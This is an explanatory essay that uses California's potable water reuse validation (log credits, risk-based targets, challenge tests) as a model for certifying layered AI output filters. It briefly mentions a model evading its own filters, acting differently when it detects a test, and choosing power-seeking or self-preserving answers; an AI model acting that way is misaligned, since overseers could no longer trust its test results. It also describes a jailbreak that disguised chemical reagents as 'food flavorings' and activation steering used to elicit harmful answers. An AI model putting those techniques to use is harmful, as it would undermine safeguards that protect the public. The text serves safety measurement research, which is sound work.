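# Potable Water Reuse Validation as a Model for Certifying Layered AI Output Filters

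## Why testing the finished product cannot show that it is safe

Potable reuse is the practice of treating municipal wastewater until people can drink it. Engineers call it indirect when the treated water first spends time in an aquifer or a reservoir, and direct when it goes straight into a drinking-water system or into the supply just upstream of a drinking-water plant. Planned potable reuse in California began in 1962 with groundwater recharge in Los Angeles County, according to the San Diego County Water Authority's *Potable Reuse Overview*. Los Angeles scrapped a project in the 1990s over political and public fears about the water's safety, according to Engineering News-Record's June 2026 article *Southern California Agencies Mount Massive Push for Water Reuse*. But utilities across the United States are now testing or adopting potable reuse.

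A utility that wants to turn wastewater into drinking water must satisfy a regulator that the water is safe. Testing the finished water cannot show this, because the tolerable levels of viruses and parasites are far below what a laboratory can detect. The regulator evaluates the treatment instead. An assessor tests each treatment process, or barrier, separately and credits it with the reduction in pathogens (disease-causing organisms) that the test supports. The credits add up to a total for the plant, and the utility monitors every barrier continuously to show that it still achieves the reduction it was credited with.

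AI developers have a similar problem. They surround a model with several safeguards, each of which stops some harmful outputs, and before release they need good reason to believe that very few get past all of them. Could the water industry's procedure provide it? No published scheme appears to give AI filters credits of this kind, so anyone making the comparison has to argue it from the separate literatures on water reuse and AI safeguards. The worked AI figures that follow are illustrative.

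### The treatment train

Engineers call the sequence of barriers in a plant a treatment train. A current example is Pure Water San Diego, which in May 2026 expected to make its first deliveries near the end of the year. It is an indirect scheme, since the water passes through Miramar Reservoir. The City of San Diego's *Pure Water San Diego FAQ* (2026) lists five steps, which start from wastewater that the city has already cleaned three times:

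- Ozone oxidises pathogens and breaks down pollutants.
- Filters of biologically active carbon then take up the by-products of the ozone.
- Membrane filtration strains out particles and the larger organisms. The pores range from about 10 nanometres to 10 micrometres, depending on the membrane.
- Reverse osmosis forces the water through much finer membranes, with pores of 2 nanometres or less, which hold back salts and most other dissolved matter.
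- Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material and proteins of any organisms that remain. Together with an oxidant such as hydrogen peroxide it also produces hydroxyl radicals, which break up organic chemicals.

Chlorine is among the most common disinfectants in water treatment, though it is not on San Diego's list. It kills organisms by reacting with their membranes, genomes and proteins.

No single barrier stops every pathogen. *Cryptosporidium*, an intestinal parasite that spreads through water in hardy capsules called oocysts, resists chlorine but is large enough to filter out. Chlorine works on viruses, but many are small enough to pass through a filter, as the USC ReWater Center's *Pathogen Reduction Crediting* (2024) explains. This is one reason California's rules for direct reuse require different kinds of treatment. A treatment train must include at least one membrane process,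 one chemical process and one ultraviolet process, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary of California’s Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation*.

### Counting in logs

Water engineers measure a barrier by its log reduction, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of pathogen density before treatment to density after it. One log is a tenfold reduction, or 90%, two logs is a hundredfold reduction, and three logs is a thousandfold reduction.

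If water contains 1,000,000 viruses per litre, a 2-log barrier lets through one in 100 and leaves 10,000. A second, 3-log barrier lets through one in 1,000 of those and leaves 10. Together the barriers let through one virus in 100,000, which is a 5-log reduction. The logs add (2 + 3) because the fractions that get through multiply (1/100 × 1/1,000). This holds only if the second barrier works as well on viruses that survived the first as it would on any others.

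Percentages become unreadable at the reductions that potable reuse needs. Several US regulations require 12 logs for viruses, which is 99.9999999999%.

A barrier's log credit, the reduction an assessor accepts for it, is often lower than the reduction it achieves. The San Diego County Water Authority tells the public that membrane filters remove viruses, and researchers have measured some virus removal. But in the United States these filters typically receive 4 logs of credit against the parasites *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia* and none against viruses, as the USC ReWater Center reports. There is still no accepted way to demonstrate the virus removal in a running plant.

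### What a sample of the water can show

The State Water Resources Control Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), which explains the reasoning behind California's direct reuse rules, gives the pathogen densities that the state considers tolerable in drinking water. The board calculated them from a tolerable risk of infection. They are about one virus in 3 million litres and about one *Cryptosporidium* oocyst in 7 million litres.

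Laboratories can concentrate and test samples of up to 1,000 litres. At California's limit for viruses, about one sample of that size in 3,000 would contain a virus. Water with a hundred times that density of viruses would still give a clean sample about 97 times in 100, even if the laboratory never missed a virus. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence that the water meets the standard.

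The rule of three estimates how many clean results are needed to support a given safety claim. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might be tempted to put its risk at zero. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk above roughly 1%, but not one much lower. The rule follows from the chance of no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a failure probability p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

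Applied to litres of water, the rule gives the volumes that a utility would have to test, and find entirely clean, to show with 95% confidence that it meets California's densities:

| Organism | Tolerable density per litre | Litres per organism | Clean litres needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enteric (gut) viruses | 0.00000033 | about 3 million | about 9 million |
| *Giardia* | 0.0000068 | about 150,000 | about 440,000 |
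| *Cryptosporidium* | 0.00000014 | about 7 million | about 21 million |

For viruses, that means some 9,000 samples of the largest practical size. According to the USC ReWater Center, one such sample can cost up to $1,000, and the concentration step alone can take up to a day. A single demonstration could therefore cost as much as $9 million, and the result would apply only to the water that the utility had sampled.

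Even a large number of tests may not show that water is safe. The City of San Diego cites more than 50,000 tests at its demonstration plant, with excellent results. These are good evidence about substances that a laboratory can measure at the levels that matter. But if every test had looked for viruses in a litre of water and found none, the upper limit on virus density would still be 3/50,000 per litre, about 180 times California's tolerable density.

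Cheaper and more sensitive tests would be of limited help because of timing. Microbial results do not normally arrive in time to stop unsafe water from reaching people, according to *Microbial aspects*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines. *Science-based pathogen treatment requirements for direct potable reuse* (Pecson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) points out that direct reuse, with no aquifer or reservoir in between, gives a utility much less time to notice a fault and react, and that a single exposure can be enough to make someone ill. Averages also mislead. Pathogens clump together and their numbers vary over time, so a short peak between two clean samples can start an outbreak.

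A utility also cannot wait to see whether anyone falls ill. WHO warns that systems for detecting waterborne outbreaks are typically inefficient in countries at every income level, and that a failure to detect outbreaks does not guarantee there are none.

Under US law, when no feasible method can measure a contaminant at safe levels, the EPA sets a "treatment technique", an enforceable procedure or level of performance, instead of a maximum concentration. The EPA's *Reviewing Treatment Methods for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards* lists *Cryptosporidium*, *Giardia* and viruses among the contaminants the agency regulates this way.

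### The layers around an AI model

The AI counterpart of a treatment train is the set of safeguards between a user's request and the output the user receives. Input filters, usually models trained to classify text, screen the request. The model's training leads it to refuse many harmful requests. Probes, which are small classifiers that need little compute, check the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text) for signs of harmful content. Output filters screen what the model writes. Later, the developer can review stored traffic and close the accounts of people who misuse the system. This review cannot recall an output that somebody already has, so it is more like a laboratory result that arrives after people have drunk the water than a barrier such as a membrane.

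Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described two generations of such filters. The first screened inputs and outputs separately. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4% on one particular set of attacks. The water industry would call this a reduction of about 1.3 logs. Attackers then exploited the separation, for example by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the output looked harmless to a filter that could not see the request. The second generation evaluates the request and the output together. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier, which makes the final decision.

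These two stages count as one barrier in log arithmetic because the stronger stage receives only what the probe has flagged, so any harmful exchange the probe misses goes through. In a water plant, every barrier treats all the water. If each stage independently missed one harmful exchange in 10, the pair would miss 19 in 100, while two barriers in series with the same miss rates would miss only one in 100. The arrangement is used because it adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses few harmless queries (0.05% in a month of real traffic).

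Sampling finished AI outputs cannot practically show that serious failures are rare enough, even though outputs are easier to inspect than water because a grader can read them. If a developer decides that at most one exchange in 100 million may produce a seriously harmful output that gets past every safeguard, then by the rule of three it needs 300 million graded exchanges without one failure. If the grader recognises only half of the harmful outputs, that number doubles. Even if the grader raised false alarms as rarely as Anthropic's filters refused harmless queries, it would send 150,000 harmless exchanges to people for checking.

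Testing the layers separately seems to require far fewer trials. The raw rate is the share of a model's outputs that would be harmful without any filters, and a filter's miss rate is the share of harmful outputs it lets through. With a raw rate of one in 10,000 and two filters in series that each miss one in 100, one output in 100 million is harmful and gets through. To show that the raw rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 outputs with no harmful ones among them. To show that each filter's miss rate is no higher than one in 100, the developer needs 300 harmful test outputs per filter, and the filter must catch them all. The total is 30,600 trials, about a ten-thousandth of the number needed to test the finished product by sampling.

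Water utilities also reduce the amount of testing they need by using challenge tests, which expose a barrier to far more of the hazard than normal use does. For both water treatment and AI filters, this reduction depends on the barriers failing independently and on the test material being at least as hard to stop as the real hazard.

### Three sources of harmful output

How well any of this carries over to AI depends on where the harmful output comes from.

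Some harmful output comes from chance failures with ordinary users. A person asks an innocent or ambiguous question, the model answers badly, and the filters miss it. These failures are the closest match to pathogens in sewage. They occur at a roughly stable rate, a random sample of traffic represents the hazard fairly, and the rule of three applies, at least until the model or its users change.

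Deliberate misuse does not follow that pattern, because the attacker chooses the trials. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to break the second-generation system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If these had been random, independent trials, the upper 95% limit on the success rate would be about one in 42,000. But an attacker who finds a working method will repeat it and may share it. The greatest concern is therefore the "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful queries. Testers found one against the first-generation filters and none so far against the second. The figure of one in 198,000 mostly measures how hard it was for those testers to find a vulnerability, and it does not predict what share of future attacks will succeed.

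A model might also work against its own filters. It could word a harmful output to get past a filter, or behave well when it detects signs of a test. Even a large number of clean test results would then be much weaker evidence of safety, because the failures would be concentrated in situations the tests left out. Water treatment has no equivalent problem, since a virus does not change its behavior because it is in a pilot plant rather than a city's supply. Red-teaming by people, such as Anthropic's 198,000 attempts, does not measure this risk, because it tests the safeguards against attacks from users.

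## Setting the required reduction from a tolerable risk

Credits for individual barriers are of little use until the regulator has decided what total a plant must reach. California derives this total from the risk of infection it will tolerate in people who drink the water. The state converts that risk into a density of organisms in the finished water and compares it with the density in raw sewage. The required total is the number of tenfold reductions needed to get from the sewage density to the finished-water density. Clements, van der Nagel and colleagues, who reviewed 30 risk assessments of potable reuse, call assessments of this kind "top-down".

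### From a tolerable risk to a tolerable density

The State Water Resources Control Board tolerates one infection per 10,000 people per year. It took this figure from the federal and state rules for treating river and lake water, and uses it for indirect reuse too. For direct reuse, it divides the figure by 365, so each day's water has to meet a limit of 2.7 infections per 10 million people. Pecson and colleagues call the daily limit more stringent than the annual one, which would let a utility make up for a bad day with many good ones.

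Sewage contains too many kinds of pathogen for a separate calculation on each, so the board uses enteric viruses, *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium* as reference pathogens, which represent whole classes. The numbers for viruses come from norovirus, because it is the most common cause of acute gastroenteritis in the United States, is abundant in sewage and infects people easily. The board sets no separate target for bacteria because it reasons that any treatment able to control the three hardier classes will easily control bacteria too.

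The board needs a dose-response curve to convert a risk into a density. The curve gives the probability of infection for a given number of organisms swallowed. Researchers have built some of these curves by giving known doses to volunteers. The curve for *Giardia* is the simplest. For an average dose of d cysts (the hardy form in which the parasite spreads), the probability of infection is 1 − e^(−rd), where r is the chance that a single cyst causes an infection, 0.0199 or about one in 50. When d is very small, this is almost exactly r × d.

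The board assumes that everyone drinks 2 litres a day. Its tolerable density for *Giardia* is 0.0000068 cysts per litre, and the figure is easy to check by hand:

2 L × 0.0000068 cysts/L × 0.0199 ≈ 0.00000027

That is the daily limit of 2.7 in 10 million. At this density a person would swallow one cyst about every 200 years, and one cyst in 50 would cause an infection, so a person would be infected about once every 10,000 years.

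The curves for norovirus and *Cryptosporidium* have two parameters instead of one, but they are also nearly straight at such low doses. The board's tolerable densities imply that a single norovirus causes infection about four times in ten, and a single *Cryptosporidium* oocyst almost every time.

Pecson and colleagues give the general formula, which also covers days when the sewage or the treatment varies:

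P = 1 − Π [1 − DR(Vₙ × Cₙ × 10^(−L))]

P is the probability of infection over a period in which a person drinks on several occasions, numbered n. Vₙ is the volume drunk on occasion n, Cₙ is the density of the pathogen in the sewage that the water came from, and L is the log reduction. The dose is Vₙ × Cₙ × 10^(−L), and the dose-response function, DR, converts it into a probability of infection. One minus that probability is the chance of escaping infection on that occasion. Multiplying these chances together, as the symbol Π indicates, gives the chance of escaping infection every time. To find the required reduction, an analyst raises L until P falls to the tolerable risk.

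### The route to 16, 10 and 11 logs

To set the sewage densities used in the calculation, the board searched studies from the United States, Europe and Australia for the highest density of each organism that a plant could expect. It uses maxima so that the water will be safe on the worst day. The last row of the table gives the older requirements for indirect reuse.

| | Enteric viruses | *Giardia* | *Cryptosporidium* |
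| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest density expected in sewage, per litre | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tolerable density in drinking water, per litre | 0.00000033 | 0.0000068 | 0.00000014 |
| Logs between the two | 15.5 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Logs required for direct reuse | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Logs required for indirect reuse | 12 | 10 | 10 |

No single rounding rule produces 16, 10 and 11. Rounding up would give 16, 11 and 11, and rounding to the nearest whole number would give 15, 10 and 11, since the unrounded virus figure is 15.48. Rounding *Giardia* down to 10 has a small effect. With 10 logs of treatment, sewage at the maximum *Giardia* density would leave about one and a half times the tolerable density in the water. The plant must achieve at least these reductions at all times, and the board makes utilities design for 4 more logs in case a fault goes unnoticed.

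The requirements for indirect reuse, known as the 12/10/10 rule, come from the same method and the same annual risk. EPA's *Summary of California's Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation for Indirect Potable Water* gives the sewage densities behind them. The densities for the two parasites match those in the table. The virus density is 100,000 per litre, a ten-thousandth of the newer figure, which is why the newer virus requirement is four logs higher. The older figure is a count of viruses that can be grown in a laboratory culture, while the newer one is a count of norovirus gene copies.

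The required reduction for *Cryptosporidium* rose from 10 logs to 11 while the assumed density in sewage and the tolerable risk stayed the same, so the tolerable density in drinking water must have fallen. For direct reuse, the board used a dose-response curve from 2016, two years after California's final rules for groundwater replenishment.

A utility that sends its water through a reservoir, as San Diego does, can meet the 12/10/10 rule in two parts. If recycled water makes up no more than 1% of what the utility draws from the reservoir, it needs 8, 7 and 8 logs before the water reaches the drinking-water plant. The state assumes the plant will provide the remaining 4, 3 and 2.

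### The dispute over norovirus

The State Board paid for much of the research that its critics cite. In one 14-month project, researchers monitored five wastewater plants that together serve a quarter of California's population. They took 24 samples at each plant and ran nine kinds of test on the 120 samples. They counted the two parasites under a microscope and measured five viruses by growing them, detecting their genes, or both. They also added known quantities of organisms to every parasite sample and every second virus sample to measure what share the method recovered, and corrected the counts accordingly.

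The older data were much weaker. For *Cryptosporidium*, the board had relied partly on a Norwegian study of 34 samples. Each sample was 50 microlitres, about one drop, so a single oocyst counted as 20,000 per litre. The study's highest value was 24,000 per litre. The Californian researchers examined a litre at a time and had a detection rate of 98%, compared with 40% in the Norwegian study.

Pecson and colleagues argue that with data this good the board should stop using maxima. A maximum treats all sewage as if it always held the highest density found anywhere. They fitted distributions to the measurements instead. On a log scale these are bell curves, so it is possible to work out how often a sample would reach the board's figures:

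| Organism | Typical (median) density per litre | Board's figure per litre | Samples that would reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norovirus (gene copies) | 10,000 | 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 65,000 |
| *Giardia* | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 1 in 160 |
| *Cryptosporidium* | about 80 | 10,000 | about 1 in 4,000 |

The norovirus entry in the last column is a rough estimate, because 120 samples are too few to show that the bell curve fits the data so far from its centre.

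The group then simulated 10,000 days of drinking. They split each day into 96 quarter-hours, drew a pathogen density in sewage from the distribution for each one, and assumed the consumer drank 20.8 millilitres in each. For each day, they found the log reduction that brought that day's risk closest to 2.7 in 10 million. For *Cryptosporidium*, nearly all the results lay between 8.8 and 9.5 logs. They took the 99.99th percentile for each organism, rounded up, and recommended 13 logs for viruses, 10 for *Giardia* and 10 for *Cryptosporidium*.

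The range for *Cryptosporidium* is narrow because the group seems to have drawn each quarter-hour's density independently, so high and low values largely cancel out within a day. In real sewage, an outbreak can keep densities high for days or weeks. If the density stayed constant all day, the worst day in 10,000 would have about 13,500 oocysts per litre under the group's distribution and would need a reduction of 11 logs, which is the board's requirement. *Virus Reduction Credits for Viruses*, a set of slides by Gerba, Bright and Betancourt (2021), similarly reports that the days with the highest pathogen loads drive the cumulative annual risk, and puts the reduction needed for viruses at more than 14 logs.

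For viruses the disagreement is about more than peaks. Pecson and colleagues did not use norovirus for their recommendation at all, because they found that reasonable assumptions about it put the requirement anywhere from 6 to 16 logs. They traced this range to three causes:

- **Genes and live viruses.** Laboratories cannot routinely grow norovirus, so they count its genes, which remain detectable after the virus has lost the ability to infect anyone. The board treats every gene copy as an infectious virus. The campaign measured enteroviruses, another group of gut viruses, in both ways and found between one and 10,000 gene copies per infectious virus. If norovirus is similar, this is worth up to 4 logs.
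- **The dose-response curve.** Under the curve that the board chose, one gene copy causes an infection about four times in ten. Under a rival curve the chance is less than one in 1,000. The choice moves the answer by about 3 logs.
- **A maximum or a distribution.** Replacing the board's billion gene copies per litre with the measured distribution takes off another 3 to 4 logs.

The group derived its 13 logs using an approach the EPA took in 1989. It combined the measured density of enteroviruses with the high infectivity of rotavirus. To be cautious, it also assumed that the laboratory had grown only a tenth of the enteroviruses present, which added one log.

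The State Board had already replied to part of this in July 2023. The monitoring campaign ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when masks, closed schools and less travel also reduced other infections. Norovirus outbreaks were significantly less common in 2020 than in other years, and the campaign's norovirus counts were well below published values from years without a pandemic. The board therefore kept the maximum from a literature review by Eftim and colleagues (2017).

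This is a good reason to distrust the measured norovirus distribution, but it affects only the third cause of the range, not how many gene copies belong to live viruses or which dose-response curve is right. It could also weaken the alternative of 13 logs, because enteroviruses spread from person to person too, so the pandemic may have lowered their counts.

The argument was also about cost. In 2022 the expert panel that state law required to review the draft rules warned that the pathogen criteria would produce "over-engineered" plants that used more energy without protecting anyone better. The State Water Resources Control Board's Division of Drinking Water answered that the virus requirement was not excessive and that utilities could easily meet it by adjusting their chlorination. The requirement stayed at 16 logs. According to the board's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024), the panel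 found in October 2023 that the revised rules would adequately protect public health. That finding does not settle the dispute, because the panel had objected that the criteria were stricter than necessary.

If the division is right about chlorine, overestimating the virus requirement by three logs costs little, while underestimating it by the same amount could make people ill. On that basis, the board's choice is defensible even if its norovirus figure is far too high. It would be harder to defend if every extra log needed another membrane.

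### The same calculation for AI outputs

A developer can set a target for its filters in the same way. It needs the number of outputs the model produces in a year (N), the raw rate of harmful ones (r) and the number of harmful outputs per year that somebody has decided to tolerate (T):

required logs = log₁₀(N × r / T)

N × r is the number of harmful outputs that would reach users in a year with no filters. Dividing by T gives the factor by which the filters must reduce that number, and the logarithm puts that factor in the same units as the credits. Each tenfold increase in traffic or tenfold cut in the tolerable number adds one log to the required reduction. Refusals already lower the raw rate r, so a developer that also claimed a credit for them would count them twice.

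California's calculation has no term like N. The state limits the risk to each person, so a large city has to meet the same requirement as a small town, and a million people drinking water that just met the standard would have about 100 infections a year. This makes sense for a hazard that mainly harms the people who drink the water (ignoring anyone they go on to infect). A per-user limit might also suit bad medical advice. But instructions for a weapon endanger people who never used the model, and the risk to them depends on the total number of such outputs. The required reduction for such harms therefore has to rise with traffic.

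The developer would also need a separate target for each class of harm, as California has for each class of pathogen, because the raw rate and the tolerable number both vary by class. It would have to decide whether r is an average or a maximum. A monthly average is a poor guide to the week after a new jailbreak spreads, which is the counterpart of a disease outbreak that raises pathogen levels in sewage.

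Measuring r is difficult. A utility can count organisms in raw sewage because they are plentiful there, but a well-trained model may produce a given kind of harmful output so rarely that the developer would have to grade millions of outputs to find one. Two research groups have developed ways to estimate such rates from far fewer outputs.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. This measures the query's risk even if it has never yet produced a failure, while a single answer shows only whether the model failed that time.

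Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than a small test. The group found that the highest values grow with the number of queries in a regular way, which makes it possible to extrapolate:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
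2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to find the score that one query in n will exceed, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three standard distributions, and the group assumes the Gumbel distribution.

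The line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, so one query in 10,000 should reach about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. The worst query in the test fails about once in 10,000 attempts, but the developer should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that fails about once in 60.

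To test the method, the group had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for versions of both from before safety training. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability in the larger set was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The method gave too low a probability, which is the unsafe kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

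The most relevant forecast for the target formula is the group's "aggregate risk", the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which is the infection formula with queries in place of drinks of water. When this risk is small, it is close to the sum of the elicitation probabilities, which is N × r in the target formula. For deployments of up to 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 20), compared with 2.5 orders of magnitude for the simpler method.

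An error of 1.3 logs in N × r causes an equal error in the target. That is as large as the entire reduction Anthropic measured for its first generation of filters, but smaller than the three-log disagreement between California's regulators and their critics over viruses.

Most of these tests used a convenient substitute for harm, the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This can be computed directly from the model's word probabilities, but it misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the group sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the probabilities were also much larger and so easier to measure.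 A keyword has the same weakness as a gene copy, because it shows that the text mentions the right substance but not that the instructions would work.

The method also worked for ordinary use. The group wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for harmless jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how often one of them would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

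The group tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue further, but extending it from a thousand test queries to the billions that a popular model receives would span six. The method fits the line to ten data points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope. It also assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is false when an attacker changes tactics after seeing the model's answers.

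### Sampling from a model steered to misbehave

Forecasting needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) need fewer answers because they sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers often, then correct for the alteration.

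They make the altered copy by steering. They run the model on safe and unsafe examples, average its internal activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to harmfulness. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely, and the size of the multiple controls how much more likely.

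The correction is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. For each harmful answer x from the steered copy, they calculate how probable the original model was to write exactly that answer, p(x), and how probable the steered copy was, q(x). The answer then counts as p(x)/q(x) of a harmful answer instead of as one. The sum of these weights divided by the number of samples is the estimate:

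estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, and h is 1 if a judge (another model) rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the steered copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times more likely to come from the copy than from the original. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples, the steered copy would give about 250 harmful answers to calculate with, while the original model would most likely give none.

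If the copy differs too much from the original, it will write harmful answers that the original would almost never produce, and a few samples with large weights will dominate the result. The group keeps the two models close by blending their word probabilities and by switching to the original after the first part of an answer. They choose the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the queries, then use the same settings for all of them.

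They tested five small and medium-sized open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Estimates from the steered copies generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In one case, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

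The agreement is good evidence only for probabilities high enough to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of the estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and the experiments don't verify them. If the original model can be harmful in a way that the steered copy rarely is, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The judge can also be wrong, and the group warns that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the judge does not recognise.

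Their most worrying result is how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the worst of the 25 rephrasings it was 19%, a difference of more than five logs. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about the raw rate from an estimate for a single query, and has to average over the many ways people phrase their requests.

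Angell and colleagues tried to predict such variation. They estimated the risk of 30% of the rephrased requests and used the results to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were close, but this test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts different rephrasings of the same request in both. The two methods still complement each other, because steering can replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used and supply reliable elicitation probabilities for a few thousand queries. Jones and colleagues' line can then extend the results to more queries.

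Neither method gives a raw rate on its own, because both groups mainly measured how models respond to dangerous requests, which are a small part of real traffic. To get r, a developer must multiply the average elicitation probability for each kind of request by that kind's share of traffic, and add the results. The developer can estimate the shares from its own records, but for requests that rarely appear in them, the share will be about as uncertain as the probability. Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside assessor could use it only with the developer's cooperation.

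### What would replace the dose-response curve

In the water calculation, the dose-response curve relates the number of organisms a person drinks to the probability of infection. The AI counterpart would relate harmful outputs to injuries. It would give, for example, the probability that one set of instructions for a toxic chemical leads to somebody being poisoned. That probability depends on who asked, whether the instructions work, whether that person could carry them out, and whether they would have found the same information elsewhere. Researchers can give volunteers measured doses of rotavirus, but they can't run the equivalent experiment with people who intend to commit murder.

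The shape of the curve would be uncertain too. At low doses California's curves are straight lines, so twice as many cysts means twice the risk. Harmful outputs may not increase risk proportionally. A hundredth copy of the same recipe adds little danger once the first has circulated, but ten individually harmless answers might together make up a complete set of instructions.

A developer could do without a curve by treating every harmful output as an injury, much as the State Board treats every gene copy as a live virus. Both assumptions are cautious, but nobody knows whether they overstate the danger by a factor of 10 or 10,000. The developer's assumption also moves the problem into T, because whoever decides how many harmful outputs a year are tolerable must already have some idea of how much harm each one does.

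The State Board says that setting the maximum risk of one in 10,000 was the regulator's job and "a policy decision" rather than a scientific result. The standard for treated river water already had the same goal, so the board could ask people who drank that water to accept recycled water without accepting a higher target risk. No regulator appears to have published a comparable number for harmful AI outputs, and for the most serious misuse there is no accepted level of risk to copy. For milder harms, such as bad medical advice, the error rate of existing services might provide a starting point.

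A legislature or a regulator could set T, ideally for each class of harm and before any particular model is up for release. The process could resemble California's, which requires a published derivation, outside scientific review, agency responses to public comments, and an expert panel's agreement before the rules take effect. In the meantime, a developer could choose T for itself, and publishing it would at least let others object. But if its filters fell one log short of the target, the developer could close the gap by deciding to tolerate ten times as many harmful outputs.

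## Validating a water treatment barrier by challenge test

Once the regulator has set the total reduction, a utility has to show how much of it each barrier provides. It does this with a validation study, which establishes how many logs of reduction a barrier achieves and under what conditions. Most of these studies centre on a challenge test, in which engineers add a very large number of organisms to the water just upstream of the barrier and count how many get through.

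California's requirements are in section 64669.45 of Title 22 of the California Code of Regulations, which took effect in October 2024 with the rest of the direct reuse rules. The protocol for a study has to cover ten elements:

1. The mechanism by which the barrier removes or kills organisms.
2. The test organism, which must be a pathogen that resists this mechanism, or a surrogate for one.
3. A challenge large enough to show the reduction that the utility wants to claim.
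4. The factors that can affect performance, such as flow or water quality.
5. An operating parameter that tracks the log reduction and that the plant can measure continuously.
6. The test method, including the challenge test and the operating envelope.
7. The method of analysing the data.
8. The method of setting the critical limits, and the plan for keeping the barrier within them.
9. The method of calculating the credit.
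10. The circumstances that would require a new validation.

The utility must submit the protocol before testing starts because the California State Water Board wants to avoid wasting resources on a study it could not accept.

### Choosing the organism

Which organism is hardest to stop depends on how the barrier works. For chlorine it is *Cryptosporidium*, and for membranes it is viruses. Water Research Australia's *Protocol Elements* defines the target as the organism most resistant to the process under test. A barrier that stops this organism should do at least as well against the others.

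The target pathogen is often a poor choice for the test. The EPA's *UV Toolkit* (2022) warns that handling it is neither practical nor good for public health. As *Uniform Protocol for Wastewater UV Validation Applications* (IUVA News) recommends, engineers usually choose a stand-in that is harmless to people, easy to grow in high concentrations and simple to count. The most common is MS2, a bacteriophage (or phage), which is a virus that infects only bacteria.

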